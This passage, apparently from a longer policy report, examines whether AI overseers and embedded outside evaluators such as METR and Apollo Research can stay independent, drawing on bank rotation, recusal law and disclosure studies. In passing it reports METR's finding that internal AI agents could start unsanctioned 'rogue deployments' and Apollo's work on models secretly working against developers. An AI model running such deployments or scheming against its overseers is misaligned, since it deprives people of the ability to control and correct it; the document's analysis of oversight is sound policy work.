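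An officer has a reason to hide a borrower's difficulties, because they may mean that the officer misjudged the company or didn't watch it closely enough. If the officer says nothing, the company might recover and nobody would find out. A successor has no such reason to keep quiet, and would rather report the problem at once than be blamed for it later.

An officer who cares only about their career will admit a problem when the career damage from admitting it is less than the expected damage from staying silent. That expected damage is the chance that someone else exposes the problem, multiplied by the damage exposure would do. Suppose that admitting the problem does 2 units of damage and exposure does 5. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected damage from silence is 1, so the officer says nothing. If a successor is about to arrive and the chance rises to 80%, the expected damage is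 4, so the officer admits the problem.

The numbers are invented, but the officers' careers did suffer more when a successor exposed bad news than when they had reported it themselves. This also supports the interpretation of the Chinese audit study, in which partners required more corrections in their last year with a client.

Rotation gave all the loan officers a reason to report problems, whether or not they were fond of their borrowers. But it probably works better on problems that people know about than on those they can't see. Someone who sincerely misreads the evidence because of escalation of commitment doesn't know there is a problem to report, so only the successor's own judgement could help.

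The timing of the effect is also less encouraging, because if officers were most candid shortly before a handover, they had presumably been less candid for much of the previous three years. Regular rechecks of past decisions would keep exposure likely throughout an overseer's term, and withholding the exact date of a handover might do the same.

The eighteen-month reviewer may doubt a few of her past decisions to clear an alarm. She has little reason to mention them before a handover if admitting a mistake at her company would hurt her career as much as having a successor find it.

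## Can outside evaluators working inside AI companies stay independent?

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies can stay only partly independent. Some of those now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI refuse the companies' money, and they can publish conclusions the companies dislike. But they need the companies' permission to be there, and the companies can cut evidence from their reports. None of the arrangements appears to limit how long an evaluator can stay, or to deal with one who has grown attached to a model.

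### The arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei cites the supervisors stationed inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised similar access.

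Unlike banks, though, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and no law obliges them to keep them.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied the six evaluators with equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can require them to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto publication.

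Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. These evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's own criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it sells help with Claude, so it has a business interest in its customers trusting the model. Anthropic (2025) announced that Accenture would form a business group around Claude and train about 30,000 staff to use it.

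OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

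Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, though it may expect another offer.

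The terms for the three other evaluators are easier to compare:

| Evaluator and host | Length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks for an assessment published in November | Employee-like, according to Anthropic | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Models, outputs and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
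| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | The same, and OpenAI must confirm what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | The same, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's version falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

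Apollo Research's evaluators can speak freely only with OpenAI employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

These restrictions may reduce the risk that evaluators absorb the engineers' outlook, because the two groups can't chat. The 2013 review of American bank supervision recommended moving examiners out of the banks' buildings for the same reason. But the restrictions may also add a risk, because Apollo's evaluators will hear mostly from people OpenAI has approved, whereas moving examiners out of a bank doesn't let the bank choose whom they question.

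### How long can an evaluator stay?

Stays have been short so far because the projects are short. Transluce's six-week stay began in early December, and it intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access. Its published terms include no term limit, rotation or cooling-off period, so the same people could come back each time. Amodei proposed "ongoing" access, which would make long stays more likely.

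The evaluating organisations have also worked with the companies for much longer than any one visit. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports going back to March 2023. METR produced 12 of them, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models, in partnership with the developers, and the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement. Three and a half years covers many generations of AI models, though it would be a short relationship for an audit firm, which can keep a European client for ten years.

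The cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols may benefit the company as well as the public, if they stop evaluators from taking trade secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies were worried about this. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

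Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would make sense to protect trade secrets, but it conflicts with the purpose of rotation. An evaluator who sees only Anthropic's monitoring has nothing to compare it with, and may come to treat Anthropic's habits as normal.

### The pressures METR has disclosed

METR has been unusually open about how its relations with companies affect its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. The companies could redact non-public information about themselves but had no right to approve the report.

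In the same report, METR explained that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this had affected the assessment. METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, challenged redactions only when they seemed important, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR nonetheless stands by its conclusions, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure.

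Those are good reasons for leaving out a claim, but readers can't tell whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard, because they have no list of the omitted claims to check. An evaluator who valued a company's goodwill might judge unwelcome evidence more strictly, as the students in Schultze and colleagues' experiments did.

METR may depend on goodwill even more than the bank regulators Beim described, who could at least demand data. METR can only ask.

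Redactions were a larger issue in METR's work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews, and studied internal data between August and October. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

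METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions. This matters because METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations.

Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the people who have seen it, so those people's ties matter more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues for publishing evidence about risk so that outsiders needn't depend on anyone's private judgement. She points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two honest evaluators could therefore look at the same transcripts and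 disagree.

At least one review suggests that close contact with Anthropic hasn't made METR simply repeat what the company believes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that disagreement, which is modest, but which an evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing its host could easily have left out.

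### Would METR pass an accountant's test?

Gyges argues, largely from METR's own disclosures, that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR had reported that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also had its offices in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally have a conflict of interest, and that the accountant's managers could not have such ties either. By that standard, METR would probably have to recuse itself.

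Anthropic's test for outside reviewers is looser, since an employee's close friend or former housemate would apparently pass it.

Gyges has three further objections, the first of which is financial. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. The second objection is that METR is much smaller than Anthropic. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The third is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

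METR partly answers the financial objection. It describes itself as funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and lists foundations such as Pew and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. It cannot accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. But that rule doesn't cover the companies' investors, and Gyges objects to investors' money that arrives through two intermediaries. METR also uses its free access to models for its own research and engineering, which makes the access more like a benefit, though some free use is hard to avoid because anyone who tests a model has to run it.

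METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts from social ties where possible and disclosing the rest in the relevant report. Disclosure lets readers discount a conclusion if they think friendship influenced it. But the evaluator with the friendship stays on the job, whereas the accountant in Gyges's comparison would have to step aside.

The objection about size is hard to answer, because six evaluators is very few for a company like Anthropic. The OCC assigned an average of 36 examiners to each large bank. METR's narrow assessments may suit its size, as long as nobody mistakes them for supervision of the whole company.

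METR's right to publish is its best protection against pressure and its only real power over Anthropic. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, METR could tell the public, which would embarrass Anthropic because it had promised access. That gives Anthropic a reason to tolerate criticism. But the right to publish doesn't let METR delay a release or order a change, so the comparison with bank supervisors overstates its power.

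Gyges is right that METR lacks the independence and powers of a legally required auditor. Its reports still have some value, because METR has told the public things that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't. Gyges suggests that METR could hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would be a cheap way to find out how serious they are.

### Rules for a very small profession

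A more formal system might rely less on each evaluator's candour. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's summary doesn't list rotation among its safeguards for independence.

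The cooling-off rule would apply to someone who left Anthropic to become an auditor and to an auditor hoping for a job at Anthropic. Financial regulators have mostly worried about the second case. The first may be just as common in AI, because much of the knowledge needed to evaluate an advanced model comes from working on one. A long waiting period would exclude some of the best-qualified auditors.

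Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American audit firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and might catch an evaluator who had become too close to a company without rotating staff. For now, the AI Evaluator Forum has a standard, AEF-1, that sets out minimum working conditions for evaluators. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its stay at OpenAI.

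Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four evaluators, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes ways to regulate evaluators. Their employers haven't necessarily endorsed it. This overlap is hard to avoid when so few people know the work, but it is another reason to want outsiders on any body that accredits evaluators.

Rotation would be difficult with so few people. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so a team of six is about a quarter of them. If METR had to replace that team every year and couldn't reuse anyone who had recently worked at the same company, it would run short of staff within a few years, even if it did nothing else. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could share expertise through subcontracting or joint teams, which might allow some rotation if the companies would accept people from several organisations.

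Another of their recommendations would make long contact harder to avoid. They argue that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so they recommend continuous automated monitoring and new reviews after a release or serious incident. Someone has to interpret the monitoring results, and keeping the person who already understands them is easiest.

### Ties to the model

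The other published rules on conflicts appear to have the same gap as Anthropic's test for outside reviewers, which ignores ties to a model.

Short projects make strong affection less likely, though some of Horstmann and colleagues' volunteers left their robot on after knowing it for only a few minutes. Reliance may be a greater risk than affection. METR received free access to Anthropic's models as part of its assessment and used it mostly for data analysis, so its evaluators were studying the company with the help of the company's own models. Someone who finds a model reliable for this work every day may start to expect it to be reliable in other ways too.

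Evaluators could become professionally invested in their work over several projects. METR recently tested OpenAI's monitoring for weaknesses and has provisionally agreed to assess it again. If the second assessment finds a serious flaw that was there the first time, METR will have to admit that it missed it. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to test methods meant to stop models from scheming, and will now examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control. Its earlier work included unwelcome findings, so a wish to stay consistent with that work may not push Apollo towards reassurance, though it could still bias its conclusions.

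METR could reduce this problem by giving the second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring to people who didn't work on the first, as audit firms do when they change the partner and keep the client. This would take only a handful of people, who could still question the original team. Evaluators already disclose who paid for an assessment and whether the company removed anything. With little extra effort, they could also disclose how long each evaluator had worked with the model or its predecessors, and whether any of them had vouched for it before.

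## Can recusal cover an attachment that is not financial?

Recusal can cover some non-financial ties. American officials and judges have to leave a matter because of family, friendship or earlier involvement in it, but the rules mostly rely on facts others can check, such as who shares a household. Fondness for an AI system produces few such facts. It is also hard to separate from a sincere belief that the system deserves moral concern, and officials don't have to step aside because of their moral beliefs.

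### The criminal rule on financial interests

The strictest American recusal rule is about money. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or a prospective employer count as the official's own.

Taking part includes signing, recommending, advising and investigating, as long as the official's role is personal and substantial. A similar rule at an AI company would cover the researchers who write risk reports as well as the executives who approve them.

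Officials who want to stay on a matter can ask for a waiver. They must fully disclose the interest to whoever appointed them and get a signed, written decision from that person, in advance, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. Members of the public can ask for a copy. An official who loved a project but had no financial stake in it would not need a waiver.

### The wider test for personal relationships

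*Personal and business relationships* (2025), an Office of Government Ethics regulation for the same officials, covers more than their own finances. Under it, employees should stay out of a matter if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality because of a household member's finances or a "covered relationship" with someone involved. Covered relationships include those with close relatives, business contacts, organisations in which the employee is active, and anyone the employee has worked for in the past year.

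Friends aren't on that list, but employees should use the same process for any other tie that worries them. In one of the regulation's examples, which closely resembles AI oversight, a Defense Department official leads the office testing a new jet engine, and the official's lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The official could justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality.

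The employee makes the first judgement. An ethics official, called the agency designee, can then independently decide whether to take the employee off the matter or authorise them to stay. The designee can consider how much discretion the work involves and how hard it would be to find someone else, but not the employee's reputation for honesty. In one example, a tax official near the end of a long audit of a company learns that their child has just joined it. The designee might let the official finish, because nobody else knows the case well and other people will review the result.

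As worded, the regulation lets the designee step in unasked only over household finances and covered relationships. If the tie is a friendship, the process depends on the employee raising it. Supervisors have a simpler option, which is to reassign the work because of impartiality concerns that the rule doesn't cover. Nobody has to find that the employee is biased. This option appears in a note to the neighbouring section, reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations.

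An AI company could handle mild attachment in this way. The eighteen-month reviewer's manager could ask a colleague to decide whether to loosen the monitoring, as an ordinary division of work. The reassignment would still be hard to explain to the reviewer, but it would leave no finding against her.

The regulation deals only with ties to people and organisations. In its jet-engine example, the official is friends with the person presenting the engine. At an AI company, the overseer may be fond of the system itself.

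### Judges who rule on their own impartiality

Section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code requires federal judges to step aside from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned", and also for several specific reasons, including a financial interest, "however small", and personal bias concerning a party. The parties can't waive the specific reasons, but if the only problem is the appearance of bias, they can agree to keep a judge who has disclosed it on the record.

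A judge who discovers well into a case that they own shares in one of the parties can sometimes sell the shares and carry on, but a judge who likes one of the parties too much has no equivalent way to remove the conflict.

The test is what a reasonable outsider would think, but the judge in question usually applies it. In 2004 Justice Antonin Scalia refused to recuse himself from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, with whom he had recently gone duck hunting. *Duck Hunting, Deliberating, and Disqualification*, a law-journal note on the episode, quotes him as saying, "I do not believe my impartiality can reasonably be questioned". Scalia argued that friendship matters when a friend's own money or freedom is at stake, but not when the case is about the friend's official actions. This is a serious argument, since judges in Washington know many officials. But Scalia was ruling on his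 own impartiality, and no higher court could review his decision.

The Supreme Court faced the problem of self-judgement in a West Virginia dispute, described in Justia's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009). A jury had ordered the Massey coal company to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his mining companies. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won, refused three times to step aside from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict.

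The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that Benjamin should have stepped aside. It didn't find that he was biased, and it accepted that he had searched his motives carefully. But the court objected that such a search is private and hard to check, so it doesn't protect against a judge who "simply misreads or misapprehends the real motives at work". The court asked instead whether an average judge in Benjamin's position was likely to be neutral.

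The same reasoning applies to AI overseers. People can weigh evidence unevenly while trying to be fair, as the students in Schultze and colleagues' experiments apparently did, so an overseer who notices no bias in herself has little evidence that she is impartial.

| Rule | Ties covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal rule for officials | Financial interests | The official must stay out unless the person who appointed them grants a waiver |
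| Regulation for officials | Household finances, covered relationships, and other ties the employee raises | The employee first, then the agency designee |
| Rule for federal judges | Financial interests, family, earlier roles, bias, and anything else that would make a reasonable person doubt the judge | Usually the judge, though a higher court may review the decision |

In one respect, an overseer's fondness for an AI system would be harder to judge than the conflict in Caperton's case, because fondness has no amount to compare. The court compared Blankenship's spending with the rest of the money in the campaign and noted that the appeal was already foreseeable when he spent it. Even so, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the majority had given judges too little guidance on when to step aside. The majority acknowledged that personal bias alone doesn't require recusal under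 the Constitution, which leaves the matter to statutes and codes of conduct.

Courts have had more success with professional investment. In a 1955 case discussed in the Caperton opinion, a judge questioned two witnesses in secret, charged one with perjury and the other with contempt, then tried and convicted both. He had no money at stake, but the Supreme Court set the convictions aside because a judge could hardly free himself from the influence of the secret questioning.

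An overseer who approved a model and must later decide whether an incident undermines that approval has a professional stake in the decision. Her stake is easy to prove because her name is on the approval, so recusal can cover it without anyone having to ask how she feels.

### Disclosure as a substitute

When recusal seems too harsh, organisations often ask people to disclose their ties instead, as METR does for social ties it can't reduce. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can make biased advice worse.

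*COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* describes an experiment with 146 students at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars that held between $10.01 and $27.06. Some students were advisors, who could handle the jars but not open them. The others were estimators, who saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value with the help of an advisor's suggestion. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisors also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Only some estimators learned that their advisor wanted a high guess.

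Advisors who profited when estimators guessed high suggested higher values, and they exaggerated even more when the estimators knew about this incentive. The estimators discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough.

In a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain offers two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisors may inflate their advice because they expect it to be discounted, or they may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. Cain also argues that most people picture a biased advisor as corrupt. They don't expect honest people to be biased without knowing it, so they correct too little. An attached overseer would usually be honest and unaware of the bias.

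A later experiment with house prices and a direct replication of it found the same effect on advisors, though the replication found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisors have a reputation to lose or their audience can punish them. An evaluator who signs a public report has more to lose than a student in the coin-jar experiment, so disclosure may work better for evaluators.

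Disclosure can also lead advisors to turn down a conflict of interest, if they have the choice. This helps much less with fondness than with shares, because an overseer can refuse shares but doesn't choose whether to become fond of something.

How well disclosure works also depends on who receives it. Lab Manager's *Study* reports on research in which journal reviewers made the same recommendations whether or not they knew about the authors' conflicts of interest. Bruton and Sacco ran an experiment on people who review disclosures and found that they tended to be swayed by their own interests or their institution's. A manager who owns shares in an AI company would be a poor judge of whether an overseer's attachment to that company's model matters.

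### Shares and social surroundings

Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators working with OpenAI, recuses anyone considered to have a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). The published details don't mention friendships, former jobs or ties to a model, or explain who decides what counts as an interest. Apollo also asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate, so the organisation has a financial tie even when its evaluators have none.

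Apollo can staff an evaluation with people who own no part of the company, which is much harder for a company that pays its own staff in shares.

People argued about this online when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character. One commenter asked why he was comfortable taking shares. The commenter thought that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't.

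Another Anthropic employee, who holds shares, replied that the shares hardly affected their decisions. They had argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, and could not remember thinking about their shares while doing so. They had also legally pledged half of the shares to charity. They thought social surroundings distort judgement far more than equity does, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could easily matter ten times as much. They added that a secure, high-status job and the pleasure of being among the few who know what is going on were also likely to bias them.

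Several people disagreed. One answered that nobody is aware of everything that influences them, so the employee's failure to notice any effect was poor evidence. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason for not relying on Benjamin's search of his motives. Another accepted that friends and colleagues may bias people more than shares do, and concluded that staff should refuse the shares and also plan for their friends' influence. A third pointed out that evidence about AI risk is usually unclear, which is when honourable people find it easiest to rationalise.

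Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He accepted the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family, but said he might give them up later. He was also unsure what the general policy should be. If only safety staff gave up their shares, without a matching raise, strong researchers might prefer other jobs at the company. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this, though people can also be afraid of losing a salary.

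The employee may be right that surroundings matter more, but nobody in the discussion had measurements. The factory audits that Short and colleagues studied are weak evidence against this view, since who paid for an audit made about twice as much difference as whether the auditor had been there before. But returning to a factory creates a much weaker social tie than living and working among colleagues for years.

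Even if surroundings matter more than shares, that isn't a good reason to ignore the shares, because the company could remove the bias they cause by changing how it pays people. Recusal does little about bias from surroundings, because the colleague who takes over the decision probably has the same friends and reads the same internal messages. Only someone outside the company could be free of those influences, and the earlier evidence on embedded evaluators suggests that even outsiders may not be.

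### Can anyone identify emotional attachment fairly?

Surveys of staff become unreliable once people can lose their jobs for answering honestly. Managers could instead watch for signs of attachment, such as a tester who thanks the model or talks about it as a friend, but those signs are easy to misread. Many people joke about software they find infuriating, and a tester who has become deeply attached may have learned not to show it.

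A company could also look for the effects of attachment by giving the same transcripts to an overseer and to colleagues who don't know her verdict, then checking whether she is consistently more lenient. This is fairer because it examines her work, not her feelings. But it needs many comparable decisions, and the more lenient judge may be right. It would also pick up the effects of tiredness and ordinary differences of opinion.

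Suppose 5 out of 100 overseers are attached strongly enough to affect their judgement. A test that catches 4 of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the other 95 would flag about 14 people, roughly 10 of them wrongly. These numbers are invented, but if strong attachment is rare, even a fairly good test will mostly flag the wrong people. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a second opinion on one decision, but it would be hard to defend if people were removed from their jobs.

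The legal rules avoid this problem by not measuring feelings. A judge whose brother is a party must step aside even if the two haven't spoken for years. The rule sometimes removes a judge who would have been fair, but it means nobody has to assess the judge's feelings.

An AI company could base recusal on similar facts, such as whether an overseer designed the model's personality, campaigned publicly against its retirement, or uses it as a companion at home. Colleagues could easily check the first two, but checking the third would mean prying into the overseer's private life. The list would also miss testers who have grown fond of the model at work, which is probably the most common kind of attachment.

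### Removal without blame

Some workplaces act on people's state of mind. The US Department of Defense has a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy has a similar one. Supervisors, medical staff and colleagues watch for anything that might make someone less reliable, and people are expected to report their own problems. If someone is going through a divorce or starts a medicine that causes drowsiness, an official can immediately suspend them from nuclear duties. The suspension is a precaution, not a punishment, and people can return once the problem has passed.

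AI companies could borrow the idea that a temporary removal needs no fault. If many overseers stepped back from a decision at some point each year, doing so would reveal little about any one of them. But the nuclear programmes have two advantages. Doctors know a good deal about which medicines impair people, whereas no one knows as much about how liking a model affects an overseer. A divorce or a prescription also has a date, while fondness builds up gradually. In both kinds of job, people who suspect that a blameless suspension will hurt their careers have a reason to hide a problem.

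Animal laboratories have dealt with emotional attachment. Staff who feed and handle research animals often grow fond of them, and many experiments end with killing the animals. The standard American guide to laboratory animal care advises supervisors to be sensitive to this attachment when they assign the killing, and some laboratories excuse carers from killing an animal they have bonded with. Laboratories don't treat the bond as misconduct, and good carers are likely to form one.

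A company could let a tester decline to retire a model she had worked with for years. She would probably ask to, as the carers do, because it would spare her something painful. But this option would not help when an overseer wants to make the decision, either because she hopes to protect a model from retirement or because she would enjoy giving it more freedom.

The carers also don't decide whether the animal dies, since the plan for the experiment has usually settled that. The laboratory excuses them from carrying out the decision, which their attachment can't change. Recusal at an AI company would have to keep attached staff from taking part in the decision itself.

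### When the attachment is a moral view

The strongest objection to recusing attached overseers is that what looks like attachment is sometimes a moral view. An overseer may oppose retiring a model because she believes it might have experiences that matter, a possibility that Anthropic officially takes seriously. Under the Office of Government Ethics' regulation, an official's "political, religious, or moral views" are no reason to stay out of a matter, and it is hard to see why an AI company should be stricter.

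Two American judges have faced a version of this argument. In 1974 a construction union accused of racial discrimination asked Judge Leon Higginbotham to step aside. He was Black and had given a speech about civil rights to a group of Black historians. Higginbotham refused, pointing out that Black lawyers had spent generations arguing before white judges without asking them to withdraw from cases about race.

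In 2010 Judge Vaughn Walker struck down California's ban on same-sex marriage. After he retired, he revealed that he was in a long relationship with a man, and the ban's supporters asked the court to throw out his ruling because he might have wanted to marry. Judge James Ware rejected the request in 2011, holding that it was unreasonable to presume a judge couldn't be impartial just because he belonged to a group that the ruling affected.

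In both cases, the people asking for recusal treated one side's position as neutral. But white judges also have a race, and judges married to women also have a stake in what marriage means. An overseer who is sure that AI systems feel nothing brings a moral view to a decision about retiring a model, just as her worried colleague does. If a company recused only the worried overseers, it would be settling the question of model welfare by choosing who may discuss it.

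The comparison has limits. Race and sexual orientation are not opinions, and a judge has to apply laws that other people wrote. An overseer at an AI company may have few rules to apply, so her opinions can affect the outcome more.

In American trials where the death penalty is possible, a judge can exclude potential jurors whose moral objections to it would prevent them from following the law or substantially impair their ability to do so. A general dislike of the death penalty isn't enough. An AI company could similarly require overseers to be willing to pause a model when the evidence warrants it. Someone who would never agree to a pause can't do that part of the job, even if their reasons are thoughtful.

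Studies have found that juries are somewhat more likely to convict when courts exclude people who object to the death penalty, because those people also tend to judge guilt differently. Excluding overseers who worry about model welfare could have a similar side effect. They may be more attentive to strange behaviour in a model than colleagues who think of it as a tool, or they may be more inclined to excuse it.

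Another difficulty is that attachment can produce the moral view. A tester who has grown fond of a model may become convinced that it has feelings, and she may not know which came first. One way to check whether the view comes from attachment is to ask whether she applies it consistently. She probably holds a general view if she would also object to retiring a rival company's model that she has never used. If she would save only the model she works with, affection is the more likely explanation, although she may know things about it that she doesn't know about other models.

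Companies can also avoid the question by judging what staff do. Google put Blake Lemoine on leave for breaching its confidentiality policy, which it could have done whatever it thought of his belief that LaMDA was sentient. Likewise, an overseer who hides a bad test result to protect a model has broken a rule, whether she acted from love or principle.

### Recusal used against dissenters

A company could also use recusal to silence people. If an overseer kept recommending that her company delay a profitable release, her manager could announce that she had become too emotionally involved and give the decision to someone more agreeable. Because nobody can measure attachment, she couldn't prove the manager wrong. Carmen Segarra lost her job at the New York Fed even though her managers had no such rule to use against her.

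In West Virginia, two of Benjamin's colleagues did step aside from the Massey case. One had been photographed on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera, and the other had criticised him in public. As acting chief justice, Benjamin chose their two replacements. One voted with him to throw out the verdict and the other dissented, so there is no sign that he rigged the result. But the judge whose impartiality was most in doubt had picked a large part of the panel.

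An AI company could reproduce this arrangement without meaning to if an executive who wants a model released decides which overseers are too attached and who replaces them. For the rule to be credible, someone with no stake in the release would have to make both choices.

The direction of an overseer's advice is a useful check on a claim that she is attached, because attachment is supposed to make people lenient towards a system. If a company removes her for attachment just after she has argued for tighter controls, the explanation doesn't fit well and someone should ask for a better one. But an attached overseer might also want a model used less because she thinks the work distresses it.

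### Should hostility count as well?

An overseer can also be biased against a system. The rule for federal judges covers bias in either direction. The judge who had criticised Blankenship and the judge who had gone on holiday with him both left the case. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that a judge whom a defendant had repeatedly insulted in court should not be the one to convict him of contempt, because few people could stay calm after such abuse. It had earlier allowed a judge to continue after milder provocation.

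An overseer's hostility can weaken oversight, although one could argue that it is less worrying than leniency and that some of it is a safeguard. An overseer who is too harsh may delay a useful product, while one who is too lenient may let a dangerous system cause irreversible harm. But an overseer who objects to everything soon loses her colleagues' attention, and they may then ignore the one objection that matters. She may also drive engineers to find ways around her.

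Most people who distrust AI hold a general view about it, and a company shouldn't recuse them for that view, just as it shouldn't recuse someone for worrying about model welfare. But a grudge against one system can be grounds for recusal. For example, an engineer whose project was cancelled to make way for a model shouldn't decide whether that model passes its safety tests, and others can verify the cancellation.

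An overseer's record of harsh findings should not count as evidence of hostility. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a judge's rulings alone almost never show bias. It added that opinions a judge forms during a case aren't grounds for recusal either, unless they reveal favouritism or antagonism so deep that fair judgement is impossible. By that standard, an overseer who has come to like or distrust a model after reading a thousand of its transcripts should stay.

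## How much expertise does rotation cost?

When an overseer rotates off a system, the AI company loses whatever they knew about it and didn't pass on. Nobody has measured how much that is. In a simple calculation with invented numbers, terms of nine to eighteen months do about equally well. Many leading AI models stay in service for about that long, so a company could often change overseers when it changes models and lose less expertise.

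### What a handover note leaves out

An overseer can easily write down the monitoring settings, open incidents and people to call, but a sense of what is normal for a particular model is much harder to write down.

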